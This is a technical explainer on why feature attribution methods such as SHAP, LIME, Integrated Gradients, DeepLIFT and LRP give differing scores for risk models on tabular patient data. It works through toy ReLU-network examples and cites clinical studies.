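# Why feature attribution methods disagree on tabular health data: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and related methods

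## Patient tables, risk models and feature attributions

A feature attribution method scores how much each input contributed to one of a trained model's predictions. Medical risk models often use tables with one row per patient, and the scores might show how much a patient's age or blood lactate raised the predicted risk of death. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT are among the best-known methods, and they often rank the same inputs differently for the same patient.

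In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict coronary artery disease from 11 features in 1,189 records. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain its prediction for one randomly chosen person, Patient 22. Their figures imply a predicted risk of about 0.34 for this patient, against an average of about 0.53. On the SHAP chart, the largest score they report is −0.15, for the type of chest pain. The slope of the ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram trace, nearly cancels it at +0.14. On the LIME chart, ST slope has the largest score at +0.19, followed by the absence of chest pain during exercise at −0.13, and the type of chest pain scores only −0.02. A doctor who saw only the SHAP chart would attribute the low risk mainly to the type of chest pain, while one who saw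 only the LIME chart would attribute it mainly to the absence of pain during exercise.

This example was intended for teaching and had no held-out test data, so the scores are not reliable evidence about heart disease. They show what two standard tools can produce from one prediction.

### What a patient table contains

Each row of the table is a patient or a hospital stay, and each column is a feature. Some features are quantities and others are categories. In the heart disease data, age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate are quantities, while chest pain type is a code from 1 to 4 in which 4 means no symptoms. The codes are only labels, so 4 is not twice 2 and a slight increase in a code has no meaning. This is a problem for any method that relies on small changes to the inputs, and *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes gradient attribution as undefined for categorical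 columns. Analysts usually work around this by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones, but then one clinical fact has several scores that they have to add up.

Laboratory values are often missing because clinicians order a test when they see a reason to, so both a missing value and the amount of testing carry information. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied records from two large Australian hospitals. The number of different pathology tests was among the top five features in every list they give for predicting a child's readmission. Logistic regression and ordinary neural networks cannot take missing values, so someone has to fill them in, often with the column's average. An attribution for lactate, for example, may then belong to a value that no laboratory measured.

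The outcome a model predicts is often rare. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, call imbalanced data commonplace in health care. A summary over all patients then mostly reflects those who did not have the outcome, and it can hide a small high-risk group. Santana-Velásquez, Salazar-Sánchez and Duitama (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data in Healthcare*, note that health datasets are also frequently small, partly because privacy rules limit sharing.

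Perhaps the most troublesome property for attribution is that many columns come from the same measurement. The deterioration data used by Brankovic and colleagues include each vital sign and columns derived from it, such as its minimum, maximum, mean and slope. A patient's current, minimum and mean oxygen saturation tend to rise and fall together, so a model can reach nearly the same prediction from any of them. The top five features of the study's tree model included both oxygen saturation and its minimum. If oxygen saturation is at the top of one chart and minimum oxygen saturation is at the top of another, the charts disagree by column name, but a nurse would read them as the same finding. The study counted agreement both by exact name and by underlying vital sign.

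### The models

Three model classes recur in the research on disagreement. One of them, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. Clinicians accept it more readily than other models, partly because its weights can be inspected.

A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by thresholds, such as whether lactate is above 2, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are the usual software. The model's output jumps when a value crosses a threshold and stays flat between thresholds.

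A feed-forward neural network passes the features through successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs behaves like a linear model within each small region of patients, but the weights differ between regions.

A model's gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of a ReLU network differs between regions of the input space, while that of boosted trees is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the output jumps.

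The output can be expressed as a probability or a logit. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Logistic regression, or the last layer of a network, produces this total before it is converted to a probability. The same change in logits can change risk by different amounts, depending on the starting risk. An increase of about 0.7 takes a patient from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%. For Patient 22, the gap to the average is about −0.19 in probability and −0.8 in logits. Two charts on different scales will therefore have bars of different lengths, and the order of the bars can also change because the conversion is nonlinear.

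Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights of a network, the order in which it receives the patients, or the rows that each tree samples. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Two networks trained on the same table with different seeds can predict about equally well but use the columns differently. Brankovic and colleagues ran each of their algorithms five times for this reason.

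### Attributions, baselines and completeness

An attribution is the score that a method gives one feature, so a table with 11 features yields 11 scores per patient. A score is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Scores for a single prediction are called local attributions. Global attributions summarise many patients, most often by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. With this method, a feature that adds 0.1 to the risk of half the patients and subtracts 0.1 from the risk of the other half has a global attribution of 0.1. A plain average would be zero because the positive and negative scores cancel.

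"Up" and "down" are relative to a baseline, the reference input or set of inputs with which the method compares the patient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including a row of zeros, the population mean and a sample of rows from the training data. A row of zeros does little harm if the analyst has rescaled every column to have a mean of zero, but in raw units it describes a patient whose age and pulse are both zero.

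Many methods satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output for the patient minus the output for the baseline. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate it with an average risk of 10% and a patient at 15%. Age might add 2 percentage points, blood pressure might add 4, and current medication might subtract 1, for a total of 5. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it constrains only the total, so 4 points for age and 2 for blood pressure would also satisfy it. For Patient 22, the SHAP scores add up to the difference of −0.19, but LIME scores are not guaranteed to add up this way.

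### Which methods fit which models

IG adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the patient, so it needs a differentiable model, in practice a neural network. DeepLIFT also needs a neural network. According to *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021), DeepLIFT first runs the baseline through the network and records each unit's activation. It then works backwards from the output and scores each unit by its difference from that recorded value.

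LIME and KernelSHAP work on any model because they only feed in altered rows and collect the outputs. LIME generates variations on the patient, gives more weight to the closer ones, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which score each feature by its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of a tree ensemble and is much faster than KernelSHAP on such models. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes methods that work on any model as a very popular first choice for clinical predictions.

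Tree models are a large part of the reason. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. Boosted trees were the main model in 44 studies and deep learning in six. Sixty-four studies reported some form of explanation, most often SHAP. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, which covers imaging as well as tables, found SHAP in about 21 of 36 studies and lists IG and DeepLIFT among the less common methods.

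SHAP is not universal, though. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease and found only 16 that used an explicit explanation method, seven of which used SHAP. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found simple importance rankings in 45 studies and SHAP in nine. Reviews that report high SHAP use often included only studies with explanations. Caterson and colleagues, for example, found SHAP in 63 of 76 such studies.

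### Three questions behind one chart

Most of these studies show their attributions as ranked bars, or as beeswarm plots with one dot per patient. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found that these two formats were the most common, typically showing 20 features with the most important at the top. Readers can take such a chart to show what the model's output depends on, how the model combines its inputs, or what causes the illness.

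Attribution methods describe how a model's output depends on its features. Patient 22's SHAP score of −0.15 for chest pain means that the chest pain column lowered the output of this particular forest relative to the average prediction, given how SHAP divides the difference among the features. Both the comparison with the average and the way of dividing the difference matter, as the LIME chart shows.

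How the model combines its inputs is much harder to recover from a list of scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues imagine a model that adds 1.2 to the risk score only when a patient is over 60 and has both chest pain type 4 and a flat ST slope. If a patient meets all three conditions and the baseline meets none, a method that splits credit equally would give each condition a score of 0.4. A model that adds 0.4 for each condition separately would produce the same scores, but it would add 0.8 for a patient who meets only two conditions, while the first model would add nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or change a model's behaviour from its structure.

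A feature attribution can describe a model faithfully and still be a poor guide to what causes a patient's illness. A risk model from 2015 gave patients with asthma a lower risk of complications because hospitals treat such patients aggressively and the model did not account for that care. A negative attribution for asthma would describe the model correctly, but it would be a dangerous mistake to conclude that asthma protects people or that these patients need less care. The number of recorded vital signs is a milder case. Staff check on patients more often when they are worried about them, so the count can help predict deterioration, but taking fewer measurements would not protect patients.

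The confusion is widespread. Most of the papers that Caterson and colleagues reviewed emphasised causal reasoning as a use for explanation methods. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* warns against treating SHAP's popularity as a sign of causal validity, since SHAP describes how a trained model uses its inputs.

### Two kinds of variation

Attributions can differ when two methods explain the same model, as they did for Patient 22. The difference must then come from the methods' baselines, their ways of removing a feature, or the random sampling that some of them use. LIME's scores for the same patient can even change between runs, because each run may use a new set of random variations on that patient's data.

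Attributions can also differ because one method explains two models. The second model may belong to another model class, or it may be the same network retrained with a new random seed. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but when LIME was applied to the same person, alcohol consumption pushed the prediction towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two. The models may really use that column in opposite ways, so the disagreement need not be an error in LIME. The more recent *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* examines differences between methods and between models on one dataset, applying SHAP and LIME to five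 models.

Published comparisons do not always separate the effect of the attribution method from the effect of the model. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared SHAP with the weights of a logistic regression and with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes scores back through a neural network. Each list of feature scores came from a different model, so a mismatch between two lists could be due to the method, the model or both. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues isolated the effect of the method by applying SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition to the same network, and the effect of the model by applying SHAP to both that network and boosted trees.

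## How the main attribution methods compute their scores

The forest behind Patient 22's charts is too large to work through by hand, but a network with two features is small enough to show every step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, used this one:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Suppose x1 is a measurement that raises a risk score, such as lactate, and x2 is one that lowers it, such as urine output, each in arbitrary units. The patient has x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The inner ReLUs leave the patient's values unchanged, so the total inside the outer ReLU is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the output is 2. For the baseline, that total is −1, so the output is 0. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the two features scores that sum to 2.

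The −1 in the formula is a bias, a constant the network adds for every patient. Here it acts as a threshold, because the score stays at zero until x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1. Most of the differences below come from how each method handles that threshold.

### Gradient and gradient times input

All three ReLUs are active for this patient, so near this patient's input values the network computes x1 − 1 − x2, and its gradient is (1, −1). One more unit of x1 would raise the output by 1, and one more unit of x2 would lower it by 1.

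Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the patient's value for that feature, which gives scores of 4 × 1 = 4 and 1 × (−1) = −1. These add up to 3, but the output rose by only 2. The difference is the bias of −1, which belongs to neither feature.

Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, x1 and x2, whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second will get back 105,000 and 10,000. The slope is larger for x2, but the contribution is larger for x1. Both rankings are correct, since the slope measures the return on one more dollar and the contribution measures how much of the total comes from each investment.

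The gradient has a more serious problem when a model's output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output. They propose a requirement called sensitivity. If the patient and the baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

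*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that multiplying by the input does not fix this and makes the scores jump suddenly at thresholds. In the example network, a patient with x2 = 1 crosses the threshold at x1 = 2. Both scores are zero at x1 = 1.99, but they are (2.01, −1) at x1 = 2.01, even though the output there is only 0.01.

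### Integrated Gradients

IG avoids both problems by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In the example, the point at α is (4α, α), and the input to the outer ReLU is 4α − 1 − α = 3α − 1. This input is negative until α reaches 1/3, so the gradient is (0, 0) over the first third of the line and (1, −1) over the rest. The average gradient is (2/3, −2/3). Multiplying it by the differences between patient and baseline, 4 and 1, gives IG scores of (2.67, −0.67), which add up to 2 as completeness requires.

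Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the gradient is zero at α = 0.2 and (1, −1) at the other four points. The average gradient is therefore (0.8, −0.8), and the scores are (3.2, −0.8), which sum to 2.4. Comparing this sum with the true difference of 2 shows that five steps are too few. Ten steps bring the sum to 2.1, and a hundred bring it to 2.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they advise adding steps until it is close enough. A very nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps. This check detects errors in the integration but not an odd choice of baseline.

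### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT computes its scores without an integral, using multipliers in a backward pass through the network. A multiplier is the contribution of one unit to another, divided by the change in the contributing unit. It is like a slope, but measured over the whole step from baseline to patient. To find a feature's multiplier for the output, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network and adds up the results, as the chain rule does with derivatives.

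For weighted sums the multiplier is simply the weight, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the Linear rule. They offer two rules for a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU. The simpler one, the Rescale rule, sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. The example takes three steps:

1. The inner ReLUs go from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 1, exactly as their inputs do, so both multipliers are 1.
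2. The total inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 2. The multiplier is 2/3.
3. The score for x1 is 4 × 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 2.67, and the score for x2 is 1 × 1 × (−1) × 2/3 = −0.67.

These are the same scores as IG's, for reasons that come up below.

The Rescale rule shrinks the positive and negative influences on a unit by the same factor. The RevealCancel rule treats them separately. It collects all positive changes to the unit's input into Δ⁺ and all negative ones into Δ⁻. With r for the unit's activation function and h₀ for its input at the baseline, the positive group's share of the change in output is

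½[r(h₀ + Δ⁺) − r(h₀)] + ½[r(h₀ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − r(h₀ + Δ⁻)]

and the negative group's share follows by swapping the signs. For the outer ReLU, h₀ = −1, Δ⁺ = 4 and Δ⁻ = −1. Adding the positive group first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding it after the negative group raises the output from 0 to 2, so its share is 2.5. The negative group changes nothing if it comes first and takes away 1 if it comes last, so its share is −0.5. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel gives (2.5, −0.5).

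The Rescale rule can be preferable to RevealCancel when small inputs to a thresholded unit are only noise. Rescale gives these inputs scores of zero, while RevealCancel may give them nonzero scores that offset each other. Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale in some layers and RevealCancel in others for their DNA models.

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, advises explaining the logit instead of the probability. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2 and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. An input of (50, 0) raises the probability to almost 1, and x1 gets a score of about 0.5 for the whole increase. An input of (100, 100) also raises it to almost 1, but x1 and x2 share the increase, so x1's score falls to about 0.25 even though its value has doubled. When the logit is explained instead, x1's score doubles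 with its value, from 50 to 100.

### Shapley values with a fixed baseline

Shapley values do not use the inside of the network at all. They need only the outputs for rows that mix the patient's values with the baseline's. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and the rest have the baseline's. With M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

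where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features, there are four mixed rows, and their outputs are v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(4, 0) = 3, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(4, 1) = 2. If x1 enters first, it adds 3 and x2 then subtracts 1. If x2 enters first, it has no effect because the output is already zero, and x1 then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of −0.5.

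Each ordering is a path from the baseline to the patient along the edges of a rectangle. Shapley values average the attributions from those paths, while IG uses the diagonal. Both methods satisfy completeness and treat interchangeable features alike. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms that IG is the natural choice among single-path methods, but they acknowledged that averaging over several paths satisfies the same axioms and called the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". The original proofs that IG is unique were also flawed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites published counterexamples and proves uniqueness under different sets of axioms. The axioms therefore define each method precisely, but they don't establish that either is the correct way to explain a risk score.

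The number of mixed rows doubles with each feature. The 11 features of the heart disease table need 2,048 rows, which is easy, but 79 features would need about 6 × 10²³. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, samples some of the rows and fits a weighted linear regression to their outputs. A row with s of the M features taken from the patient gets the weight

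(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite for the pure baseline and the pure patient, which forces the regression through both and so guarantees completeness. With 11 features, a row with one patient value has a weight of about 0.09 and a row with five has about 0.0007. Nearly empty and nearly full rows count most because they show a feature's effect almost alone or almost last. In the two-feature example, the regression has to satisfy φ1 + φ2 = 2 while coming as close as possible to φ1 = 3 and φ2 = 0. It settles on (2.5, −0.5), the exact Shapley values.

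TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles without listing the mixed rows, which combine one patient's values with those of a baseline row. A mixed row affects a tree's prediction only through the leaf it reaches. For each leaf, the algorithm finds which features must come from the patient and which from the baseline to reach it, then calculates the leaf's contribution from the number of features in each group. It sums these contributions across all the trees. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, used these exact values to explain systems in which a neural network prepares features for a tree model. TreeSHAP scores the tree model's features, and DeepLIFT carries those scores back through the network.

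### Averaging over several baselines

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT from one baseline to a set of them. Lundberg and Lee first proposed it with the average patient as the single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that this is the wrong order of operations for a nonlinear model. If the aim is to compare the patient with a population, DeepSHAP has to explain the patient against each baseline row separately and then average the scores:

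φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ φᵢ(x, x′), over all baseline rows x′ in the set D

With two baseline rows, (0, 0) and (2, 1), both with an output of 0, DeepSHAP averages the DeepLIFT-Rescale scores computed against each row. The scores are (2.67, −0.67) against (0, 0) and (2, 0) against (2, 1), where x2 does not change and x1 accounts for the whole rise in output. Their average is (2.33, −0.33). A single DeepLIFT run against the average row, (1, 0.5), gives (2.4, −0.4).

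Neither result matches the exact Shapley values for these two rows, which are (2.25, −0.25). Because DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values one unit at a time, the review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators. Using more baseline rows would not remove this bias, whereas KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

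Expected Gradients, which some software offers under the name GradientSHAP, does for IG what DeepSHAP does for DeepLIFT. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as the average of IG over baseline rows and rewrite that average in a form that is cheap to sample:

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

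Each draw picks a baseline row x′ from the data and a point α between 0 and 1 at random. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, a draw of α below 1/3 gives scores of (0, 0) and any other draw gives (4, −1). The average over many draws approaches (2.67, −0.67), the IG scores. With the two baseline rows from before, it approaches (2.33, −0.33). Scores from a small sample can fail to add up to the total that completeness requires, and two runs can give different scores.

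Erion and colleagues needed an estimate that took little compute because they wanted to use attributions during training, for example to push a mortality model towards relying on fewer features. One draw per patient per training step was enough for that, but a chart of a single patient's attributions needs many more.

### LIME

In the version of LIME that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe, every feature becomes a switch that is either on, with the patient's value, or off. LIME draws random settings of the switches and chooses the linear model g that minimises

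Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the altered row z and the patient's row, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. The user also limits the number of features that g can use, so on a wide table many features get no score.

If "off" means the baseline value, LIME uses the same four outputs as the Shapley calculation: 2 with both switches on, 3 with only x1 on, and 0 in the other two cases. When all four rows count equally, the fitted weights are (2.5, −0.5), the same as the Shapley values. If each switch turned off halves a row's weight, the fitted weights become (2.33, −0.67). As σ shrinks further, they approach (2, −1), the change in output from switching off one feature at a time. These limiting weights add up to 1, and the regression's intercept accounts for the other 1 of the output of 2 with both switches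 on.

LIME can also vary the measurements instead of switching them on and off. If all the variations stay on the patient's side of the threshold, the network is linear there and the fitted slopes are (1, −1), the plain gradient. LIME's scores can therefore be close to either Shapley values or a gradient, depending on how the software varies the inputs. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and their KernelSHAP is essentially LIME with weights that produce Shapley values.

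### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed forward. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for images. In the common ε-rule, unit i receives from unit j in the next layer

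Rᵢ = zᵢⱼ / (Σ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its weight, bⱼ is the bias, and ε is a tiny number, with the same sign as the rest of the denominator, that prevents division by zero. In the example, x1 feeds in 4, x2 feeds in −1 and the bias is −1, for a total of 2. The relevance to share is also 2, so the scores are (4, −1), and the bias keeps −1.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, introduced by Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, uses a root point as its reference, meaning an input close to the patient where the output is zero. It multiplies the gradient at the root by the difference between the patient and the root for each feature. The nearest root to (4, 1) is (3, 2). The slopes just above the threshold are (1, −1) and the differences are (1, −1), so the one-step scores are (1, 1). The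 score for x2 is positive because the patient has less of the protective feature than the root point does. Finding a root is hard for a large network, so the deep version performs a small expansion at every unit. Its scores are never negative by design, so the deep Taylor scores that Brankovic and colleagues compare with SHAP can show that a feature mattered but not that it was protective.

### The same function in a different network

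The example network can be rewritten with the threshold in another place:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

When x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1 − 1) equals ReLU(x1) − 1, so f and g give the same result. When x1 is below 1, both return 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every possible patient.

DeepLIFT-Rescale still gives them different scores. In g, the input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 3, a change of 4, while its output goes from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. The input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The score for x1 is 4 × 3/4 × 1 = 3 and the score for x2 is 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. Both sets of scores add up to 2, so checking completeness does not reveal the difference.

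| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 3 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 3 |
| IG | (2.67, −0.67) | (2.67, −0.67) | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (2.67, −0.67) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (2.5, −0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| Shapley, fixed baseline | (2.5, −0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 |

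The scores differ because f and g apply the threshold in different places. In f, the threshold is in the outer ReLU, which combines x1 and x2, so the Rescale rule shrinks both scores by a third. In g, the threshold is in a unit that only x1 enters, so the rule reduces only x1's score and leaves x2's at −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues define implementation invariance as the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Integrated Gradients meets it because it uses only the function's gradients, and Shapley values and LIME meet it because they use only the model's outputs. DeepLIFT does not, because it multiplies average slopes from separate units, and those averages depend on how the designer or the training process has divided the calculation into units.

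RevealCancel gives the same scores for both networks here because each side of the cancellation has only one feature. When a side has several features, the rule divides that side's total among them in proportion to their inputs, which is also an approximation that depends on the network's layout. Whether LRP satisfies the property depends on how it treats the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP violates the property, although the ε-rule above gives (4, −1) for both networks. If the bias receives no share, LRP gives (2.67, −0.67) on f and (3, −1) on g, the same scores as DeepLIFT-Rescale.

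Training could in principle produce either version of the network, so a difference like this would be an artefact rather than a finding about patients. Chen and colleagues (2021) concede that DeepSHAP does not guarantee implementation invariance. They suggest using it for debugging and generating hypotheses, but recommend interpretable models or methods with stronger guarantees for high-stakes decisions.

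### How the methods split an interaction

Implementation-invariant methods can still give different scores, as IG and Shapley values do for the example patient. In this example, the effect of x2 depends on x1, since urine output cannot lower a score that is already zero. An additive list of scores has no separate entry for this interaction, so each method has to divide it among the features, and the two methods divide it differently.

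IG and Shapley values can give different scores for a product of features, such as x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Changing both features raises the output from 0 to 1, but changing either alone leaves it at 0. IG averages each feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal α. The slope for x1 is 2·x1·x2 = 2α², which averages 2/3, and the slope for x2 is x1² = α², which averages 1/3. IG therefore gives (2/3, 1/3), with the higher score going to the feature with the higher power. The Shapley scores are (1/2, 1/2) regardless of the powers, because whichever feature is changed last adds the whole 1.

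This matters for patient tables because analysts often transform laboratory values, for example by taking logarithms. If the analyst stores the square of x1 as the column u, the same model becomes u·x2 and IG now gives (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley values remain (1/2, 1/2) because the mixed rows describe the same patients and produce the same outputs.

IG and Shapley values can differ even more. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two values, min(x1, x2), at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller value, so IG gives it all the credit, (1, 0). Shapley values split the credit equally, (1/2, 1/2), because the output stays at zero if either feature does. DeepLIFT's rules differ in the same way when the minimum is built from ReLUs. The Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, and RevealCancel divides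 it equally.

Equal splitting can even hide the direction of an effect. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score of 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 to the score if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second. Its Shapley value is the average, +1, and cough has the same value. Both symptoms would look like mild risk factors on a chart, although removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

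### When the methods agree

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices: what an absent feature means, what the patient is compared with, which path connects the two, which altered rows count as nearby, and what quantity passes backwards through a network. A linear model makes most of these choices irrelevant. Ancona and colleagues prove that when the model is linear and the baseline is zero, gradient times input, IG, LRP, DeepLIFT and the removal of one feature at a time all give the feature's weight times its value. With a nonzero baseline, IG, DeepLIFT and Shapley values still agree, and give the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline.

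Logistic regression is linear in logits, so these methods agree on that scale. They can disagree about the same model on the probability scale. Suppose a baseline patient has a logit of −4, or a risk of 1.8%, and that x1 adds 4 to the logit and x2 adds 2, which raises the risk to 88.1%. IG divides the rise of 86.3 percentage points in the ratio 4 to 2, giving 57.5 to x1 and 28.8 to x2. Shapley values give 62.2 and 24.1. The two methods differ here because converting logits to probabilities creates an interaction between x1 and x2.

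*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows when IG and fixed-baseline Shapley values coincide on tabular models. The two methods always give the same scores if the model is a sum of smooth functions of single features, however curved those functions are. They also agree on products of different features, such as x1·x2 or x1·x2·x3, and on sums of all these terms. They differ when a feature in a product is raised to a higher power, as in x1·x2², and when the model takes the maximum or minimum of two features, an interaction that ReLU networks naturally produce.

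A network fitted to additive data may not be perfectly additive itself. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2022 by simulating 10,000 rows from an additive formula with five features and training a ReLU network on them. IG and Shapley values agree exactly for the formula but differed slightly for the fitted network. The differences were larger with a second formula that contained interactions, but most of them were already present when the methods were applied to the formula itself. They concluded that users can choose between the methods based on convenience, and favoured Shapley values because IG does not work on trees. However, their simulated features were independent, whereas many columns in patient tables are correlated.

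IG and DeepLIFT often give similar scores because IG and DeepLIFT-Rescale are identical in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a logit as its output. In such a network, each ReLU's input changes at a constant rate along IG's straight line, so the ReLU's average slope over the line equals its change in output divided by its change in input, which is the Rescale multiplier. The first version of the example has two layers, but its inner ReLUs never switch for this patient, so it behaves as if it had one.

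The equality can fail with a second active layer. In g, the input to the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −0.25 while x1 is below its threshold, and then rises to 2. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints, 0 and 2, so it treats the outer ReLU as passing everything through. IG uses gradients along the whole line, including the third of it where the outer ReLU outputs 0. Deeper networks have more places where this can happen, although the errors may be small or cancel out.

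In 2017 experiments on image and text models, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, especially for simple networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the narrower claim that the approximation holds in the limit of small steps between the baseline and the patient. In that limit, both methods reduce to the gradient times the difference between the patient's values and the baseline.

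The other equivalences that Ancona and colleagues prove also depend on the network:

- LRP with the ε-rule equals gradient times input if every nonlinear unit is a ReLU.
- LRP with the ε-rule equals DeepLIFT-Rescale with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear units return zero for an input of zero.

A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions. IG with a zero baseline then also gives the same scores, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the patient. Without the −1, the example network outputs 3 for the patient, and all four methods give (4, −1). Shapley values still differ, giving (3.5, −0.5), because x2 has no effect when it is added first. Networks for patient data normally have biases, so this equivalence rarely holds exactly for them.

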